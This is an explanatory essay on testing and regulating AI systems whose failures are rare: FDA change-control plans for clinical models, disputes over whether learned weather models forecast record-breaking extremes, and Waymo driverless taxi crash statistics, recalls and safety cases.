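Singh concluded from the 2021 study that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight. Regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, and a manufacturer that changes it significantly has to apply again. This process suits a pacemaker better than a model that hospitals should retrain regularly. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*, and the agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

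In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for retraining, testing and release, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can provide for local adaptation, so that the software differs from one hospital to another. The main safeguard is that the manufacturer must commit to the test and the pass mark before it knows how the retrained model will perform.

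A plan governs only changes to software that goes through the FDA as a medical device. If a hospital starts ordering its blood tests at a different hour, the model's results can get worse even though the model hasn't changed, and someone has to be monitoring them to notice. The plan also has to specify the right test. Epic's first version would have passed a test that required an AUROC of 0.85 over the whole hospital stay, but would have failed if the test had covered only the period before the doctor's first order. Two retrained copies could both pass even the stricter test and still flag different patients after a change of routine. To catch this, the protocol would also have to include altered records like those D'Amour and colleagues used.

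## AI weather forecasts when records are broken

A weather model cannot be trained on observations of heatwaves hotter than any on record, whereas a hospital can retrain a sepsis alarm on its own patients. Such heatwaves are becoming more common as the climate warms, and they are the ones people most need to be warned about.

### How the two kinds of model work

For decades, weather services have used *physics-based* models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for how its state changes. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Training gives the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the state some hours later. To forecast several days ahead, the model repeatedly uses its own output as the next input, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

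Learned weather models still depend on physics-based ones. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining past observations with a fixed version of its physics-based model. ECMWF's AI ensemble also starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions computed by a physics-based system.

ECMWF put its first learned model, AIFS Single, into operation on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). It later added AIFS ENS, an *ensemble* that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF reports that AIFS ENS runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Version 2 of both learned models has run alongside the physics-based system since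 ECMWF upgraded all its systems on 12 May 2026.

The US weather agency NOAA also runs learned models as a supplement to its physics-based ones, as Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. Britain's Met Office still bases its forecasts and severe weather warnings on physics-based models and is assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 only in experiments, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*.

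### A test on a quarter of a million records

Learned models often beat physics-based ones on standard scores, but those scores average over all weather, most of which is ordinary. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage holds for weather outside the range of the training data. In a talk about the study, Zhang and colleagues illustrated a reason for doubt with several neural networks that fit the same data almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but behave arbitrarily outside that interval, another case of underspecification.

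The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in the test year counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many of these records, because it can break the record in thousands of neighbouring cells and do so again twelve hours later. Because each month has its own records, a mild day in January can also count as a heat record.

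The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are *deterministic*, meaning they give a single value for each place and time. Forecast error was measured as root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). All three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times.

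HRES had smaller errors than the learned models for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrowed after the fifth. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors hardly grew with the margin for cold records and grew much less than the learned models' errors for heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas the laws of physics have no such limit.

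The learned models also tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they share training data, so comparing one with another is a weak way to catch errors. Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Fischer called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecaster who predicts record heat every day appears excellent if a tester looks only at days when a record fell, because the tester ignores every day with a false alarm. A careful forecaster who predicts a record only when one is likely appears worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. It affects any test that selects its cases by outcome, including one that compares forecast errors only when records were broken.

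Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in two main ways. They calculated each model's positive predictive value (the share of its forecast records that occurred) and its sensitivity (the share of actual records that it forecast). They also shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down in steps to measure how much positive predictive value it lost as its sensitivity rose. HRES had the better trade-off for all three kinds of record.

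Their other check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome. They kept only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. Selecting cases this way does not favor a model that exaggerates, but it leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict. The check therefore covers far fewer cases and cannot test for missed records, the failure that matters most for warnings.

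### Why a perfect forecast can look too timid

In October 2026, three papers, one of them co-written by Zhang, re-examined the result. All three start from the premise that a deterministic learned model usually forecasts an average. Training to minimise squared error pushes a network towards the mean of the outcomes possible from the same starting conditions, and that mean is less extreme than many of those outcomes.

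Suppose everything forecasters can know in advance leaves tomorrow's temperature with a normal distribution, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The local record is 41 °C, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a record is 6.7 per cent. The best single forecast, in terms of squared error, is 38 °C. On the days when the record falls, the average temperature is

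38 + 2 × φ(1.5) / 0.0668 = 38 + 2 × 0.1295 / 0.0668 ≈ 41.9 °C,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The perfect forecast of the mean is therefore 3.9 degrees too low on those days. The table shows what happens when a tester selects larger and larger margins.

| Days selected | Share of all such days | Average temperature | Shortfall of the perfect mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
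| above 41 °C | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | 3.9 °C |
| above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| above 43 °C | 0.6% | 43.6 °C | 5.6 °C |
| above 44 °C | 0.1% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, even though nothing caps this forecast. The forecast also never predicts a record, even though records occur on one in 15 such days. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any distribution, selecting outcomes above a threshold makes the ideal mean forecast too low on average, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Growing errors are therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

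However, the arithmetic does not explain why HRES, a single run of a physics-based model, did better on the same records. If HRES were one random draw from the same distribution, it would depend only on what forecasters can know beforehand, so it would be no hotter on days that go on to break the record than on other days. It too would average 38 °C, and because individual draws scatter around 38 °C, its squared error would be even larger than that of the mean forecast. To have smaller errors on the records, HRES must have had better information about them, been biased towards extremes, or benefited from the data used to judge it.

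*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that on heat records, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to HRES being a single run, which does not shrink towards the mean. But a random draw would be above the mean only about half the time, so this cannot be the full explanation.

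### Misses against false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied different scores to the same forecasts. It compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and with a newer learned model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022, judging all four against the same data. For heat records, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, the models' errors were very different.

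| Heat records in 2022 | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the model missed | 47% | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| Forecast records that did not occur | 65% | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| Records forecast for each one observed | 1.52 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, so it caught more of the actual records but also raised more false alarms. It generally did best on a score that counts only observed records, as it had in Zhang and colleagues' study. It also did best on that score for cold and wind, where it forecast about the right number of records, so a bias towards extremes cannot explain the whole result.

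The ranking changed under a *threshold-weighted* squared error, which includes every day but counts only the part of an error that concerns values beyond the record. At longer lead times all the learned models then beat HRES, and Aurora was usually best. This score is not neutral either, because it gives false alarms a larger penalty than misses. If a forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature turns out one degree above it, the penalty is 1. If the forecast is one degree above and the temperature one degree below, the penalty is 3. The opposite weighting would suit a city where a missed heatwave leads to deaths and a false alarm leads to a few cancelled events.

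A third score first converts each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the relation between its forecasts and the actual outcomes in the test data. Much like AUROC, it ignores any consistent tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes and measures only how much information the forecasts contain. HRES no longer had a consistent lead on this score. Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted errors into parts and found that most of the difference between models came from calibration. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

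This weakens the claim that learned models cannot predict records, but it does not make their raw forecasts safe to use. The conversion uses outcomes that a forecaster would not yet have, so it shows the most a correction might achieve. Someone who relies on Aurora's single-valued forecasts for warnings still misses nearly three in four heat records. Biegert and colleagues leave open whether any score is suitable for judging such forecasts of extremes.

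### Forecasts that give a range

An ensemble of forecasts avoids much of this difficulty. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the local record, the estimated chance of a record is 20 per cent, even if the average forecast is well below the record. Physics-based ensembles start each run from slightly different conditions. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that its learned ensemble gets its spread from random noise, which the network learns to turn into a realistic range of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues did not test learned ensembles, but they expected them to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

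Wessel and colleagues tested this expectation using 2022 data on heat over land. They compared two operational learned ensembles, WeatherGen and Google's WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and scored every day, with or without a record, so that false alarms counted. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for the probability of a record was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better.

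Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the observed heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above the whole physics-based ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. A standard statistical correction based on earlier years reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9 to 16 per cent. Its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned ensembles, but a weather service that applies such corrections would gain less from switching to a learned ensemble than the raw figures suggest.

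Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four other sets of learned ensemble forecasts, one also from WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble. They measured how far each new record exceeded the old one in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. Their main score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome but counts only the part beyond a threshold. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better when it was two units higher. Ten days ahead, they scored 2 to 10 per cent better at the first threshold and 26 to 46 per cent better at the second.

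The growing lead is weaker evidence about great heatwaves than it appears. Only 28 heat values in the test exceeded the old record by two units, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble overestimated the probability of such heat about eightfold, so it lost most of its points on days without such heat. On the 28 values themselves, WeatherNext 2 did 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble, by a measure that covers the whole distribution. The evidence for cold is stronger, because all four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the extreme values that occurred, at least two days ahead.

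For wind, three of the four ensembles were ahead at every threshold two days in advance. At ten days, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5 per cent behind for winds two units beyond the record. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout, while GenCast-mini, a reduced version of a larger model, was always behind. A buyer therefore cannot infer how well an ensemble forecasts storms from how well it forecasts heat.

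### Which data count as the truth

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many extreme ones. The studies used different grids and thresholds, and they also treated different data as the truth. Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. They can use ERA5 or the *HRES analysis*, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts its forecasts. The HRES analysis comes from a newer model with a finer grid than ERA5's.

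These reconstructions often disagree about whether a record fell. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how this can affect a ranking by taking deterministic forecasts of the heat records of 2020, made two days ahead, and changing only the data used to calculate the errors.

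| Error on the same heat records | Against ERA5 | Against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

HRES is either the worst of the four models or clearly the best, depending on which dataset is taken as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, which in this table would mean comparing GraphCast's 1.42 with HRES's 0.87. They also judged all the models against the HRES analysis. HRES won again, as it does in the right-hand column, even though the operational GraphCast had an unfair advantage because its training data included HRES analyses from the test year. It is still unclear whether HRES forecasts the heat better or only scores better because it resembles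 the data used to judge it.

The finding about wind is more robust. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than all three learned models, whichever reconstruction was used to select the records and whichever was used to measure the errors. The result still depends on how cases are selected. When both HRES and a learned model had forecast a wind record, the learned model was closer to ERA5.

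Weather stations avoid this problem because their thermometers do not share the grid of either reconstruction. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations. For station heat records, the learned ensembles' Brier scores were 7 to 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 16 to 19 per cent better at 84 hours. This is the best evidence that their advantage on heat is real, because the same learned ensembles had scored worse than the physics-based one at 72 hours when judged against ERA5. Even so, half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, and 62 to 63 per cent were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based one.

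### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, compared versions of a single learned model, FourCastNet, rather than the different kinds of model involved in the disputes over scoring. They trained one version on all ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For the others, they removed all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale, either worldwide or from a single ocean basin. They then tested the versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

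Sun and colleagues report that all the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the standard score did not show that anything was missing. But a model trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. The test selects storms by strength in the same way for every version, so the forecaster's dilemma cannot explain a difference between them.

The versions trained without strong storms from only one basin were more encouraging, because the model showed some ability to apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This may partly resolve the conflict over records. London first reached 40 °C in 2022, but training data from the whole world already included such temperatures. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in a model's training data. Success on local records is therefore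 weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems, and a heatwave or storm without precedent anywhere would be a much harder test.

FourCastNet is an early deterministic model, and newer systems do better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. However, those ensembles had strong cyclones in their training data, so the test does not show how well they would forecast such storms without that data. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling gaps in training data with extreme events from climate simulations, which can produce plausible storms and heatwaves that have not yet happened.

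### What the dispute leaves open

Nobody has yet shown whether learned ensembles have a ceiling. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule one out, and they suggest retraining without extreme events in the training data, as Sun and colleagues did. The two studies of ensembles and records each cover a single year, and the largest records are too few to support firm conclusions. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases, so record floods remain untested in this debate.

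The systems have also changed since the tests. In May 2026, ECMWF merged the separate HRES forecast into its physics-based ensemble and stopped running GraphCast, Aurora and other outside models. The ensemble already had a finer grid than the 2022 version that Wessel and colleagues tested. None of the studies of records covers AIFS, the learned system that ECMWF now operates, so its users have to rely on evidence from other models.

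Zhang and colleagues advise weather services to run AI and physics-based models side by side, as ECMWF and NOAA already do. When only one predicts a record, the duty forecaster must still decide whether to issue a warning. That decision depends on how often each model has been right in similar situations, and on how much worse a missed heatwave would be than a needless warning in that city.

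## Driverless taxis and the statistics of rare crashes

Zhang and colleagues could test weather models on more than 160,000 heat records from a single year. Serious car crashes are far rarer. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to cities including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In the US cities where it operates, human-driven cars are in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every five million miles. Waymo's cars now drive more than four million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Even at that pace, evidence about the worst crashes accumulates slowly, and Waymo keeps changing the software while it does.

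### Where the cars may drive alone

A driverless car's *operational design domain* covers the streets, speeds and weather in which it may drive without a human. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International, which means that they do all the driving inside their domain and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Level 5 cars, which would have no such limits, do not yet exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

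The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue. This is the car's *fallback*, a simpler behaviour for situations that the main software cannot manage. Some aircraft systems can fall back on a second controller that engineers have verified mathematically. The safety of a car's fallback depends on where it stops. A taxi that halts in a freeway lane or across a junction creates a new hazard, unlike one that pulls over in a side street.

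A car can also request *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere answers a question or gives advice while the software continues to drive. Waymo says that this has been part of its design from the beginning, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with the industry's best practice. Stopping and requesting help both depend on the car detecting that something is wrong, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will drive down it without doing either.

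### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Human drivers in the US had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose every mile carries the same independent chance F of a death. By the 3/n rule, the number of miles without a death that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that F is no higher than the human rate is

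n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance of roughly 275 million miles. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

Kalra and Paddock treated 275 million miles as a lower bound, because answering other questions requires much more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester has to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths.

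| What the miles should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

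The last row is for a test with a 20 per cent chance of missing a real improvement. Tests based on injuries need far fewer miles than tests based on deaths because human drivers cause about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths.

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so they must have passed 275 million in July. Reaching that distance does not show whether they have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and a single death would mean failing the test. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road in the country, whereas Waymo's cars mostly drive on city streets. Waymo says that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately and counts them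 together with serious injuries.

### Old miles and new software

Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes that the failure rate F stays the same, but each software update can change it. Waymo widely deployed one release in mid-September 2025 and replaced it between 5 and 17 November, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA noted that autumn that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so that release covered perhaps 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate.

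Most of the car stays the same from one release to the next, so miles driven on earlier releases are still some evidence of how safe the new one is. Engineers have to judge how much weight to give those miles, because the formula can't determine it. Pooling miles across releases can also hide a decline in safety. If a release that accounts for 16 million of 271 million miles doubles the rate of injuries, the overall rate rises by about 6 per cent, which looks like random variation.

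Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because, it says, dividing them would leave too few crashes in each part. It also says that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers commonly pool data on a technology such as automatic braking even across manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far. It does not establish whether next month's release is safe, which Waymo says it determines by testing each release before deployment.

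### The crash comparison

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis operate. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights each district by the share of its taxis' miles driven there. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police, but does not adjust the rates of crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

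A fair comparison also needs the same unit for taxis and human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that crashes once in 100 miles crashes as often as those cars, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its taxis and human drivers.

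The table gives its results for the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
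| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury: vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury: one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury: single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions. A likely reason is that other drivers run into the taxis, which even a perfect driver could not always prevent.

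Three serious crashes are enough to support a strong conclusion, despite the small number. For a count of three, the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its 95 per cent confidence intervals gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the underlying average. If the benchmark is right, the rate of serious crashes is therefore between 85 and 99 per cent below it. The figures for single cities are much weaker. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 there, and an equally dangerous fleet would have none about 15 per cent of the time. In Los Angeles human drivers would have had about ten, so luck is a poor explanation for Waymo's zero.

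*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published by Waymo's researchers in a peer-reviewed journal, describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can recount the crashes because companies have to report them to NHTSA. IIHS did so for 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Its researchers then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes from all companies, only 22 per cent qualified.

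Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The overall rate varied widely by city. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the results evidence that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and said that the federal reporting system could not monitor a large expansion.

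### Disputes over the benchmark

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a taxi can beat it without being better than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober or attentive people drive. Before release, it compares its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulated conflicts. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo addresses the related complaint that many human drivers have old cars without modern safety equipment. In 25 million miles of driving, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

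An objection that is harder to dismiss, raised by analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Weighting the benchmark by district makes the comparison fairer within a city, but it doesn't show how safe the taxis would be in places where they do not drive. None of the cities in the data has much snow. Because the mileage data are annual averages, the weighting also doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo leaves freeway driving out of the comparison because it has too few such miles, so its crash rates are not evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways.

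Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate of injury crashes would be 32 per cent lower, but Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82 to about 74 per cent. Critics also note that a taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is just as large.

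Given these replies, Waymo's taxis very probably injure people less often than human drivers do on the same city streets. The replies do not address dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to a collision. Waymo's comparison, like police records of human drivers, includes only crashes in which something touches the vehicle, so it does not count a taxi that blocks a road or drives past a warning sign without being hit.

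### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and wait for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on while the signals were still active. The recall report attributes this to two parts of the software. One moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and had not caused this problem before. The other predicts what other road users intend to do. After the release of 20 August changed how it makes these predictions, the software began to classify the car as obstructing the bus it had stopped for, so the car moved on. In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the update activated a dormant fault.

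Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, but its engineers identified the cause only in October, while investigating an increase in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report about a taxi that drove around a bus near children getting off. The Austin school district eventually documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it would comply.

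Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall, the formal notice of a safety defect, on 10 December. The software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. No collision had occurred. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

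On 12 January 2026 another empty Waymo passed a bus in Austin that was picking up children, this time because of a remote worker's error. The car had stopped correctly and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Human drivers are evidently a low standard here, but the case also shows that a remote answer can override a correct decision to wait.

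In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if later changes fixed what the first correction missed. The inquiry is meant to find out what caused the later incidents.

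### When the traffic lights went out

Remote assistance can also fail by being too slow. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and taxis waiting at junctions added to the jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and later said it would give the cars information about power cuts to help them cross dark junctions more decisively.

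A help desk that copes easily on ordinary days can fail during a power cut. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes half a minute to answer. Answering them keeps about eight people busy. If every car instead reaches an unlit traffic light every two minutes and sends a request each time, the same fleet needs 250 people. Staffing for the average number of requests assumes that cars get into difficulty independently of one another. A power cut affects them all at once, and each waiting car makes the street harder for the next one to get through.

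### Water and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for four years. The same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, while engineers worked on a permanent solution. Such a restriction is quick to apply and easy to check, but it depends on the company predicting where flooding will occur.

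Problems at freeway roadworks were harder to fix. In the Phoenix area, Waymo taxis drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay area drove between the cones that closed a lane, as The Washington Times (2026) reports from the recall filing. Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, and others had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, began updating their software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

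In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US, and on 19 November it filed another recall, for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The company reported no collisions from these events and had not yet finished a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

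A second recall on the same day followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The taxi had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

In another open case, the cause may be the car's speed before anything went wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and the crash statistics count the collision as one injury to a pedestrian. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Good braking does not settle whether the car should have been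 more cautious outside a school at drop-off time, which NHTSA is investigating.

### Safety cases

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone, and recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot projects. A *safety case* combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim in the argument rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence. Waymo's main claim is that its driverless service carries no unreasonable risk. Its engineers divide that claim by type of hazard, decide in advance what results would be acceptable, and assess each new release against those criteria.

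A simplified branch for school buses might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car remains stopped until the bus withdraws its signals.
- **Argument:** the car recognises the signals, it stops for them, and no other rule can make it move again too early.
- **Evidence:** recordings of real buses test the recognition, and simulated encounters test the stopping. A separate set of simulations tries to provoke every other rule that can set the car in motion.

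The last set of tests might have exposed the August 2025 fault before any child encountered it. Mileage could hardly have done so, since cars running earlier releases had driven some 100 million miles without showing the behaviour. Engineers can also run the tests on each release before it goes into service and repeat them after every update.

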